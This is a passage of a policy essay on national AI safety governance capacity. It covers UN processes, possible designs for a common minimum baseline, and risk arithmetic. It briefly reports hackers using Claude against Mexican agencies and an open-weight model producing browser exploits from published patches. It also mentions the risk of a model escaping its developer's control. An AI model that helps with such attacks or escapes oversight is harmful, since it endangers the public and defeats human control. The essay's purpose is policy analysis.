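# A common baseline for national AI safety governance: what it should contain and how less-resourced states could reach it

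## What national AI safety governance capacity is, and how unevenly it is spread

National AI safety governance capacity is a state's ability to understand, test, set conditions on and respond to the AI systems used in its territory, whoever built them. Most states do not build such systems. Their ministries buy them and their citizens download them, usually from companies in a handful of other countries. Since 2024, the United Nations agenda has included the question of how a government can protect people from the failures of a product it did not make and only partly controls.

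AI safety governance joins two overlapping fields. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, describes AI safety as the technical, institutional and regulatory work of making AI systems reliable and secure and of preventing harm. AI governance, in the same account, is the wider set of norms, institutions and processes through which societies shape the technology. A state has safety governance capacity when it has enough of these institutions, and enough skilled people in them, to do the safety work for its own population.

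### Governing AI without building it

People easily confuse governance capacity with the more familiar idea of AI readiness. Readiness is how well a country's connectivity, skills, data, computing power and policy prepare it to adopt or build AI. A country can have fast internet, a national AI strategy and thousands of programmers and still employ nobody to check whether a model gives safe answers.

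Access to AI is a separate matter, because much of it is outside a country's control. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), domestic conditions help determine whether a country is ready to use AI, but access also depends on geopolitics and on who controls the chips, data centres, models, data and sales channels. Even a well-prepared country can lose access if a supplier withdraws. Anyone with a phone and a connection can open a chatbot, so access can also be widespread in a country that has made no preparations.

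Very few countries can build the most advanced AI systems. The World Bank notes that the largest American data-centre companies plan to spend more on equipment than many countries produce in a year, and it advises most developing economies to adopt and adapt what others have built. Following that advice makes governance capacity more important, because a country's clinics, schools and tax offices will then run on imported models.

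Governments have begun to draw these distinctions. The co-chairs of the UN's first global meeting on AI governance, held in July 2026, saw emerging agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone". Their summary, excerpted by the UN's digital technology office (ODET) in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also distinguishes between the abilities to develop AI, govern it and benefit from it, which are all affected by divides in infrastructure, skills and institutions.

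### What a health ministry would need

Suppose a health ministry buys a chatbot from a local firm to answer patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. The firm wrote the interface and some instructions, but the answers come from a language model that a foreign company trained and runs in a data centre abroad. Supply chains like this are common. The World Bank traces a similar one for a maize farmer in Brazil who sends a chatbot a photo of a diseased plant. The application's developers may work in India, the model may come from the United States, and the training data may come from every country that grows maize. A speaker in a session transcribed by the United Nations said that AI was already entering countries through procurement systems and vendors, faster than institutions could keep pace.

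No intergovernmental body has adopted a list of what the state in this example must be able to do. Applying the definition above to the case gives roughly the following:

- Find out what it has bought. Officials need to know which model produces the answers, where patients' data go and who can change the model. If the foreign company updates it, the advice that patients receive may change overnight, although nobody in the ministry has touched anything.
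- Test it. This calls for an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or of how safely it behaves. Doctors might write several hundred questions of the kind their patients ask, in the languages their patients speak, agree on what a safe answer must contain, and score the chatbot against that before launch and after every major update.
- Set conditions on it. A contract or a law has to oblige the seller to announce changes, keep records, hand over safety documents and stop the service on demand.
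- Respond when it fails. A nurse who sees a dangerous answer needs somewhere to report it. Somebody then has to work out whether the error is a single case or a pattern, warn other clinics, suspend the chatbot if necessary and give patients another source of advice in the meantime.

Small states are keenly aware that they lack the third ability. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, an interviewer asked the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign laboratory's models in an emergency. Mottley agreed and said that the power to stop using a product "has to be a condition of the sale", according to a UN News report republished by allAfrica (2026).

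The ministry could not substitute published research for its own tests. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The developer's published score for its model, probably from an exam in English, would be little help in predicting how the chatbot handles a question about malaria drugs written in a regional language.

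It also matters whether a model is open-weight or closed. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and run it. A ministry that chose one could keep a fixed copy on its own servers, test it, and continue using it after the developer had moved on to newer models. It would also need machines and engineers, and might have no company to call when something broke. With a closed model, the ministry in effect pays for access to a model that the developer can alter or withdraw. The choice may be narrowing, as the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that developers release openly has fallen steadily since 2020.

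To do everything on the list, the ministry needs staff, legal authority, some computing power and people who know the local languages and diseases, but it does not need to train a model. These requirements are still a lot for a poor state, though meeting them is a far smaller undertaking than building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time.

### How unequal the capacity is

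Nobody has published a count of the states that could do everything on that list, so officials use substitutes. Three figures recur, and each should be interpreted with some care.

The most striking evidence of this uneven spread comes from cybersecurity. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, told reporters in November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six (UN News, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). An incident response team is a standing group that receives reports of computer security incidents and coordinates the response. Gill cited the *World Development Report 2026*, but the six in that report are countries, not teams. High-income countries host more than 500 such teams, while six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the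 Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the global association of such teams. The World Bank took the figure from its own 2024 note, *Digital First Responders*, which de Salins and Collett wrote in partnership with FIRST.

The comparison is between teams and countries, so dividing one number by the other gives nothing meaningful. The 500 teams probably include many company teams, since FIRST's members range from national agencies to Google, Airbus and Samsung, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). A country can also have a national team that has not joined. Membership is one common route to international recognition, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and teams differ widely in mandate and technical skill. The data are also dated, since FIRST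 grew during 2025 to more than 820 teams in over 110 countries.

Comparing countries with countries is fairer, and it still shows a gap. Citing FIRST, the World Bank (2025) reported that as of 2024, only five of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and ten of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had at least one operational team. Together, that is 15 of 48 countries, or fewer than a third.

These are computer security teams, not AI teams. They would matter in a case like the one in Mexico in December 2025, when hackers used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to attack government agencies and steal 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. A state may have to respond to harm from a model it never bought. But a computer security team may have no mandate to act when a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, because there has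 been no security breach. The figure is still useful evidence, because a country without a working team for cyberattacks, a much older problem, probably has none for AI failures either.

AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise government, are a more direct measure of national capacity. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Sengupta, the institutes' international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. The network became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. India is not on that list, but it announced its own institute in January 2025.

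Ten of the UN's 193 members therefore have an institute, a plan for one or a seat in the network. This count may overstate capacity, because a seat does not prove that a country has a working laboratory. Australia, for example, belonged to the network before it announced in 2025 that it would set up an institute. The count may also understate capacity, because other governments may do similar testing under another name and the Commission's seat gives the rest of the European Union an indirect share in the network. Eight of the ten are high-income countries, and none is low-income. Sengupta treats Kenya's membership as significant but largely symbolic progress, since differences in capacity within the network persist.

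In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If 163 countries attended, that is about two thirds of them. The UN News report, carried by allAfrica, paraphrased his remark and did not list the countries or explain how they were counted.

Guterres's figure cannot be right if taken literally, because 193 states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Even if he meant only the dedicated AI summits that governments have held since 2023, the figure is hard to reconcile with the 92 countries and international organisations that signed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026. It may refer to a narrower set of negotiations. It is plausible that many governments are new to these talks, but the exact figure needs a source before anyone relies on it. In any case,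 taking part in these talks does not give a ministry the means to test a chatbot.

### The UN bodies and meetings

The UN's present arrangements for AI rest on the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024 and Guterres has called the first universal agreement on AI governance. It led to two bodies, one for evidence and one for discussion.

| Date | Step | What it did or will do |
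|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Committed member states to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Set up both bodies, by consensus |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Brought governments together with companies, researchers and civil society; produced a co-chairs' summary |
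| 23 November 2026 | Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown | Issued a call for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Will draw on the scientific panel's next annual report |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its 40 members were selected through an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. It first met in March 2026, launched a preliminary report on 1 July and released a brief on capacity-building the day before the Bridgetown summit. For a government with no testing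 body of its own, the panel may be the nearest thing to independent technical advice, although it does not check specific products for individual ministries.

The Global Dialogue is the forum for governments. The better-supported count of countries that sent delegations to Geneva is 163, given by both the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, an account of the official summary. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170. Two other large digital conferences took place in Geneva that week, and the organisers counted participants from 177 countries, so the higher figure may include people who came for those events.

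In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to the ITU. Most other groups ranked safety first. The two priorities are hard to separate for a state that cannot test the AI systems it imports.

At a summit in Bridgetown hosted by the UN and Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that countries' ability to manage AI risks "remains deeply unequal". He called for a common foundation for AI safety, with support so that every country could put it into practice, and wanted member states to develop this framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he urged the Security Council to work towards common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up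 guardrails for AI* (2026).

These are proposals, and member states have not agreed on any minimum that a state must reach. The Compact and the resolution, which they have adopted, provide for evidence, discussion and a general commitment to capacity-building. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome for Bridgetown, and Gill said in advance that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so it will be up to his successor and the governments that meet in New York in May to turn his call into an agreement.

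## What a common baseline means, and what it does not

A baseline for AI safety governance is a minimum that every state should reach and any state may exceed. UN officials use the word often and loosely. In his opening speech in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" but did not define the phrase (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The phrase could mean a law that companies must obey, a laboratory that each government must staff, or a list of tests that everyone accepts. A country could have any one of these without the other two.

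A useful baseline requires a state to reach a minimum acceptable level in each of four abilities. The health ministry that bought a chatbot needed all four: finding out what it had bought, testing it, setting conditions on it and responding when it failed. A country with excellent testers but nobody to take a nurse's report of a dangerous answer would do quite well on average, but its patients would still be at risk.

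### Floors, ceilings and shared rulebooks

Under a common baseline, national rules can still differ above the minimum, and often in how they reach it, whereas harmonisation would make them the same. For example, one country could require a formal risk assessment by law, while another could write the same requirement into its purchase contracts. Brazil's AI bill would take the first approach, according to *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI.

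Interoperability means that national systems can use each other's tests, reports and terms. Two countries can both meet a baseline and still be unable to use each other's results, perhaps because one grades a chatbot's medical answers out of five and the other only passes or fails them. They can also interoperate while both are below any sensible minimum, for example by exchanging incident forms when neither investigates the incidents. Guterres put the minimum first at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, when he described common safety measures as the foundation for interoperability, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*.

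Best practice is what the best-equipped states do, so it makes a poor minimum. Dias reports that in 2025 the United States allocated $82 million to its AI safety institute and Britain $65 million. Brazil initially allocated roughly $7 million to comparable work, and India $2 million. A minimum set at Britain's spending level would exclude Brazil and India, two of the world's largest users of AI, as well as poorer states such as Malawi.

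A baseline can accidentally become a ceiling, which limits how strict a state may be. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes minimum documentation that developers everywhere would disclose, together with templates for mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's approval of a product. If a strict country had to admit any chatbot that a lenient country had approved at the minimum, its tougher rules would bind only its own firms. Camelli and de Mooij want rules to work together "without forcing uniformity", so such an agreement would need a clause that lets importing countries require more than the minimum.

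### Rules and abilities

A rule baseline is a minimum set of requirements that national rules place on AI developers and users. A capacity baseline is a minimum set of things a state must be able to do.

The AI Child Safety Pledge that Guterres proposed in Geneva has three rules for any system that a child can access. Companies must carry out child-specific safety tests under independent oversight before they deploy the system. They must not let it generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to a person who can help.

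A parliament could copy those rules into law in one session. Checking whether a homework app stops and finds help for a suicidal child, in the child's language, takes testers who know the language and have access to the app. The child also needs a counselling service with somebody on duty. Two countries with identical laws could therefore give children very different protection.

Some discussions of a minimum are about readiness to use AI rather than safety governance. Dias describes a planned UN fund as an effort to bring every country to a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. Xinhua reported that participants at the November summit in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, to give countries a basic level of computing power. Testers could also use those chips, but a country could meet both minimums and still have nobody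 who checks what a hospital's chatbot tells patients.

### What to measure: inputs, processes or outcomes

Whoever writes a capacity baseline also has to decide what counts as evidence that a state has met it. For incident response, with invented figures, the options look like this:

- An input standard sets resources. The state employs at least three full-time staff to handle AI incidents and gives them a budget.
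- A process standard requires a procedure. The state publishes an address for reports, names the officer who reads them and settles in advance who may suspend a system.
- An outcome standard sets a result. The officer answers every serious report within 24 hours and decides within three days whether to suspend the system.

Inputs are the easiest to count but the hardest to compare between countries. Three officials may be enough for Barbados but far too few for Indonesia, and a salary that attracts an engineer in one capital would be too low in another. Procedures suit countries of any size, but a ministry can copy a procedure, issue it as its own and never use it.

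Outcomes are closest to what patients care about, but they are hard to measure. A small country may go a year without a serious report, and an office with a 24-hour deadline has a reason to leave hard cases out of its log. A drill partly solves these problems. An outside team submits a realistic false report and times the response, so that a written procedure produces a result people can observe.

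Rich countries also struggle to measure whether their oversight of AI works. The British government still lacks ways to do this, according to a May 2026 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) summarises the institute's complaint that policymakers have concentrated on principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments. If Britain cannot yet show that its oversight works, very few states could initially meet a baseline that required such proof.

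A universal outcome standard is even harder to set for AI testing. A Singapore pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers showed that acceptable error rates differ sharply between clinical tools and customer-service chatbots. Some of the practitioners Dias interviewed concluded that international standards should prioritise professional expertise and openness about the process over fixed methods, thresholds or results. Dias also suggests that countries that find technical tests too difficult could begin by checking how organisations manage their AI. That is a reasonable place to start, but a firm can follow every management procedure and still sell a chatbot that gives incorrect drug doses.

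### The proposals of 2026

Governments have adopted none of the proposals below. Guterres set out his "common foundation for AI safety" in Bridgetown, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its parts. Two months earlier, Costa Rica's science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Partnership on AI chief executive Rebecca Finlay called for a "common reference baseline for safety" in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). Partnership on AI also published the brief by Dias. The Institute for Human Rights and Business asked for a shared baseline of principles and standards in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

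| Proposal | What the minimum would cover | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres, common foundation (November) | Safeguards, testing, transparency and oversight, with support for states | Mostly rules |
| Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, reference baseline (September) | Existing principles, codes and technical standards | Rules |
| IHRB, shared baseline (before the July dialogue) | Principles and standards that governments and companies both endorse | Rules |
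| Dias, assurance tools (February) | Methods for checking AI systems and the people who check them | Part of a capacity baseline |
| Camelli and de Mooij, roadmap (January) | Developers' disclosures and governments' own use of AI | Rules, beside a separate scheme for access to computing and skills |

Guterres's foundation has six parts. Countries would share safety measures, test AI systems in similar ways, set clear safeguards and standards, and require a basic level of transparency. Independent evaluators would assess and oversee advanced models, and every country would get support to apply the other five parts. Only the support directly concerns what a state can do, and Guterres did not say what level of capacity it should help a state reach. "Independent evaluation" could mean evaluation by a national laboratory, an international one or a private auditor, which matters a great deal to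 a country deciding whom to hire.

Gill, Guterres's envoy, by contrast, said that countries could use the framework to build "their own national AI safety infrastructure", according to UN News, which sounds much more like a capacity baseline. Guterres's remarks at the summit covered both interoperability and capacity, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (谭, 2026). He said that no single model fits every country, and asked for comparable evaluations, common terms and lessons from serious accidents, all of which serve interoperability. He also wanted countries to get better at checking whether AI systems run safely in local conditions, which is a matter of capacity.

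The framework would not be a treaty, so a government could ignore it without breaking international law. Singapore prefers a treaty. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that usually starts with general duties and institutions and leaves the detailed rules to later agreements. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause in AI development, but that institutions could be useful for setting safeguards and standards.

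The summit also issued its own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, the Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. In its account, Xinhua mentions no level that a state would have to reach.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay would build their reference baseline from texts that already exist. Once governments could see the "current regulatory floors", they argue, each could decide what to build first. They name six sources, which supply quite different things:

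- The OECD AI Principles, first adopted in 2019 by a club of mostly rich countries, supply general values such as transparency, robustness and accountability, and advice to governments on policy.
- The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from 2023, is a voluntary list of actions for developers of advanced AI, including finding and reducing risks before release and reporting a model's limits.
- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, supply the idea of risk thresholds. Companies promised to define the risks they would find intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that line.
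- UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI supplies human-rights principles and policy tasks for governments, among them assessing the effects of AI systems on people.
- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supplies technical and management standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI risks.
- The American standards agency, NIST, supplies a voluntary method for managing risk that organisations can apply to a particular system.

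Together, these would form a fairly complete baseline of rules for developers. A health ministry would learn much less from them about how many staff it needs or what those staff must be able to do. UNESCO's recommendation comes closest to covering this, because it sets tasks for governments.

Another problem is who wrote the existing rules. Dias cites a 2024 survey by a UN advisory body, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven leading AI governance efforts outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the G7 code and the Seoul summit. A rule can be sound whoever wrote it, but some of those 118 governments will probably want to reopen texts they had no part in writing. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay would ground their baseline in international human rights law, which more countries have joined, and they also want funding for poorer countries to take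 part in the talks.

The brief by Dias covers methods of assurance, which means checking and showing that an AI system meets stated criteria. It is inconsistent on whether a baseline exists. Its summary leaves "identifying a global baseline of assurance tools and techniques" to future work, but its closing points state that a universal baseline already exists, with examples such as red teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses), benchmarking, auditing, certification and accreditation. The two statements are compatible if these types of tools exist but nobody has yet chosen the particular tests and pass marks.

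The choice will be difficult because tools made for one country do not always work in another. A widely used English-language test for bias covers race, gender, religion and several other categories but omits caste, so Indian testers had to rewrite its questions, translate them into seven languages and develop new measures. India and the United States can both require testing for bias, but they cannot use the same test unchanged.

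For a state that only buys AI, the most useful item in Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap may be its proposed minimum operating standards for the AI that governments themselves use. The standards would cover procurement, transparency, auditability and human oversight, and would extend to private contractors. A ministry could apply much of this through its purchasing office without waiting for a national AI law.

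### Four hard cases

A common baseline should specify the functions each state needs and let the state decide which of them to share with others. A microstate that imports all its AI would fail a baseline that required a national testing laboratory, but it could meet a requirement to obtain a test, whether from a neighbour or a regional institute, and to have someone at home who understood the result.

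Some functions are hard to share. The microstate must itself be able to refuse a product or stop using it, and its clinics and banks need someone to call. It may also want compensation. In the Bridgetown interview about a "kill switch", Mottley also agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Her government can write such a term into a contract with a supplier, but the agent could come from a company with which it has no contract. Even the products the government chooses may come without one. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may never deal with a seller.

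A state with an AI law and no staff to apply it counts as a success under a rule baseline. Suppose its law bans the sale of medical chatbots without a safety certificate. Dias found that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and people to take on AI, and the main standards are still poorly understood. If nobody can issue the certificate, either the law keeps every medical chatbot off the market or officials stop enforcing it. Foreign law fills some of the gap, since the firms in the Global South that check their AI are mainly those with international clients, but it doesn't help with a chatbot that a local firm sells to local clinics.

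A state can also have skilled testers but no legal powers. For example, a university group might show that a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice about pregnancy. The group could publish its findings and contact the developer, but it could not demand the chatbot's hidden instructions or records of past failures, and no official could order the service to stop. This state would meet a baseline that covered only testing, just as a state with rules but no staff would meet a baseline that covered only rules.

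New domestic powers would not remove every legal barrier to evidence. An American privacy law stops companies from giving users' communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymous form, unless the governments have a suitable agreement. Domestic law can also get in the way. Dias describes a Kenyan research organisation that had to use costly methods to test AI safety while complying with data protection rules. For this state, the minimum should include legal access to the evidence its testers need and the power to act on what they find.

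A large state that hosts open-weight developers may have the staff, laws and laboratories to pass every test of how well it protects its own population, yet still leave people in other countries exposed to risks from those developers' models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people elsewhere can copy and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Barbadian government, for example, can test the model, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained it. Only the host government can require checks before release.

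Dias lists control over training data, checks on customers' identities and clear records of downloads among the practices that open-weight models need. Identity checks and download records become much less effective once a user passes on a copy. Checks before publication therefore deserve more weight than they would for a closed model, which the developer can still correct or withdraw.

### A uniform, tiered or role-based minimum

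One minimum can fit all four states if it is short and lists what a state must be able to do: know which important AI systems are in use, obtain a relevant test, impose conditions, and receive and act on reports of harm. The microstate can meet it with help. The state with no staff and the state with no powers would both fail, but each could see from its failure what to fix. The large host state would pass without having to do anything on behalf of anyone else.

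A uniform baseline sets the same requirements for every state. It is simple, treats governments as equals and avoids arguments about how to classify them. The difficulty is deciding how demanding to make it. A baseline low enough for Barbados to reach soon will not require a host state to inspect a frontier developer, and most UN members will fail at the outset if negotiators raise it enough to include that requirement.

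A tiered baseline would expect more of states with more resources. Poorer countries would get a realistic first step and a reason to take the next one. But a low tier could become permanent, and companies might treat it as permission to sell less carefully tested products in those countries. Wealth is also a poor guide to what a state can control. A middle-income country with one successful AI laboratory can inspect a model before release, which a rich country with no AI developers cannot do.

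A role-based baseline assigns duties according to what each state controls. Every state would meet the common minimum for the AI that its people use. States that host developers would also have to require tests before release, see that developers publish usable documentation, and warn other governments of serious faults. Of the three designs, only this one deals with the fourth case directly. It could also give poorer states longer to reach the common minimum, as the tiered design does, without lowering that minimum for their citizens.

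The roles are not always distinct, however. If a Kenyan firm downloads a Chinese model, retrains it on medical records and publishes the result, Kenya becomes a host of sorts. It would be reasonable to ask Kenya to account for the firm's changes but not for the original training. Negotiators would have to attach duties to particular acts, such as training, altering or selling a model, and decide how large a developer must be before the duties apply.

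Host states could also refuse to accept host duties. Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems, according to Xinhua. Rules on frontier systems would fall mainly on the few governments with authority over those companies. Advanced AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China, as Chatham House notes, so host duties would have little effect unless those two countries accepted them. The common minimum depends less on the two countries, because other governments could start building the four functions while the argument over host duties continued.

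## The arguments for a shared minimum, and the objections

People who call for a common baseline rely on four arguments: AI harms cross borders, countries compete by loosening their rules, every state owes its own people protection, and governments need compatible tests and reports before they can cooperate. These arguments justify different things. The duty to protect one's own people has the firmest support and would hold even if the other three arguments failed. The argument that countries compete by loosening their rules is the weakest, at least for the largest AI developers.

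### Harm that crosses borders

1. Some AI harms start in one country and injure people in others.
2. A state that cannot notice and stop such a harm is more likely to let it spread.
3. Some states are much less able to do this than others.
4. Therefore everyone is safer if the least able states reach a minimum.

There is good evidence, at least in computer security, that the harm can cross borders. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the Firefox browser. Software makers often publish a security fix some time before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. The model did this for six versions of the browser and produced working attacks for about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, but anyone who downloads such a model can run it in one country and attack people in another.

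It is less clear how much a state's governance capacity changes the odds of harm to other countries, and nobody has measured it. A country that tests chatbots well can still fail to catch a hacker. The abilities that protect foreigners are mostly those of police and incident response teams. A health ministry that checks a chatbot's medical answers protects its own patients but does little for people in neighbouring countries.

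Economists would call protection from spreading harms a public good, because nobody can be shut out of it and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good need not be the sum of all contributions and can also depend on the smallest or the largest. Barrett applied the same distinction to countries in his book *Why cooperate?*. The examples below come from that book, as Anomaly (2009) describes them in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*. The last column is an interpretation.

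| Rule | Amount everyone gets | Barrett's example | Possible counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Slowing climate change | Money to help weaker states |
| Weakest link | The smallest x | Eradicating polio | Stopping attackers who can work from any country |
| Best shot | The largest x | Diverting an asteroid | Inventing a good safety test that others can copy |

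The rule affects how much countries will do voluntarily. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that cuts its effort below everyone else's immediately lowers its own protection, so it has little chance to free-ride. Each capable country can wait for another to act under the best-shot rule. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less than usual in the weakest-link case and by more in the best-shot case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, strongly confirmed this pattern in experiments.

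That is encouraging only if the weakest country can afford to contribute. If it can't, richer countries have a selfish reason to pay, but each would prefer that another did, since the money has the same effect whoever gives it. A weakest-link problem among poor states can therefore become a free-rider problem among rich ones, which Anomaly criticises Barrett for ignoring.

Uncertainty about how much is needed makes the problem worse. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which a group had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. Governments similarly don't know how much capacity is enough. An agreed minimum would not settle that, but it would give them a common level to aim for.

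#### A worked example

Suppose that ten states each have a 10% chance per year of letting a serious AI harm spread, while 180 better-prepared states each have a 0.1% chance. These figures are invented, and they assume that a failure in one state doesn't change the chance of failure in another. The chance that no state fails in a given year is 0.9¹⁰ × 0.999¹⁸⁰, or about 29%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 71%.

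| Change | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| The 180 stronger states halve their risk | 68% |
| Nine of the ten weakest states reach 0.1% | 26% |
| All ten reach 1% | 24% |
| All ten reach 0.1% | 17% |

Almost all the available gain comes from improving the ten weakest states, and most of it comes from reducing their risk to 1%, which is still ten times that of the others. This favours a modest minimum that states can reach soon. In this example, most of the benefit remains even if one state refuses to take part, unlike in a true weakest-link problem, where improving nine of the ten states would achieve nothing.

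This result depends heavily on the assumption that states fail independently. Many countries use the same few models, so one flaw could defeat several governments at once. If the ten weak states always failed together, the chance of at least one failure would start at about 25%, and cutting their risk to 0.1% would lower it only to 17%. Failures among the weak states would be rarer than in the original example, but each would involve all ten.

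#### If the danger starts with frontier developers

The calculation is very different if the harm can start only in the states that host frontier developers. If there are three such states, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Raising capacity in the other 187 states would leave it at 14%, whereas halving the risk in each of the three hosts would cut it to about 7%. Better incident response elsewhere might limit the damage, but it would not prevent the failure.

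This is the best objection to spending heavily on a universal minimum for the sake of global safety. The means of building the most advanced systems are concentrated in a few countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Guterres also gave the leading countries a special role in September 2026, when he said that those with the highest capacity at the frontier should exchange information and agree on common guardrails, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

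A testing office in Malawi, for example, can't prevent a model from escaping its developer's control during training. But some frontier risks soon spread beyond the countries that host frontier developers, because developers elsewhere release open-weight models with similar abilities. Estimates of how soon this happens vary with the test used.

| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
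| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores of the best public models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Overall scores, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry for Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Offensive cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the delay had grown to 93 days, only because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Developers may have reached the same score earlier with private models, so the true delay could be longer.

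Epoch AI's average uses its own index of overall ability. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the group's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a similar gap in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

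The estimated gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed the frontier by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, so a dangerous ability that only three governments could control in January might be available for download by the autumn, without effective safeguards. The host states have to deal with it before release. Every other state has a few months to prepare, which is too little time to set up a laboratory but may be enough to warn banks and hospitals if someone is already responsible for doing so.

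The concentration objection therefore limits what a universal minimum can be expected to achieve, and it is a good reason to put specialist testers and diplomatic effort into the host states first. The other states should still have officials whom people can call, particularly since the officials who would answer a clinic in Barbados could not be reassigned to inspect an American developer.

### Competition in lax rules

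1. Safety rules cost AI developers time and money.
2. Some developers will move their firms or projects to countries with weaker oversight.
3. Governments that fear such moves will weaken their rules or adopt none.
4. Therefore a minimum that every state adopted would stop countries from gaining by undercutting one another.

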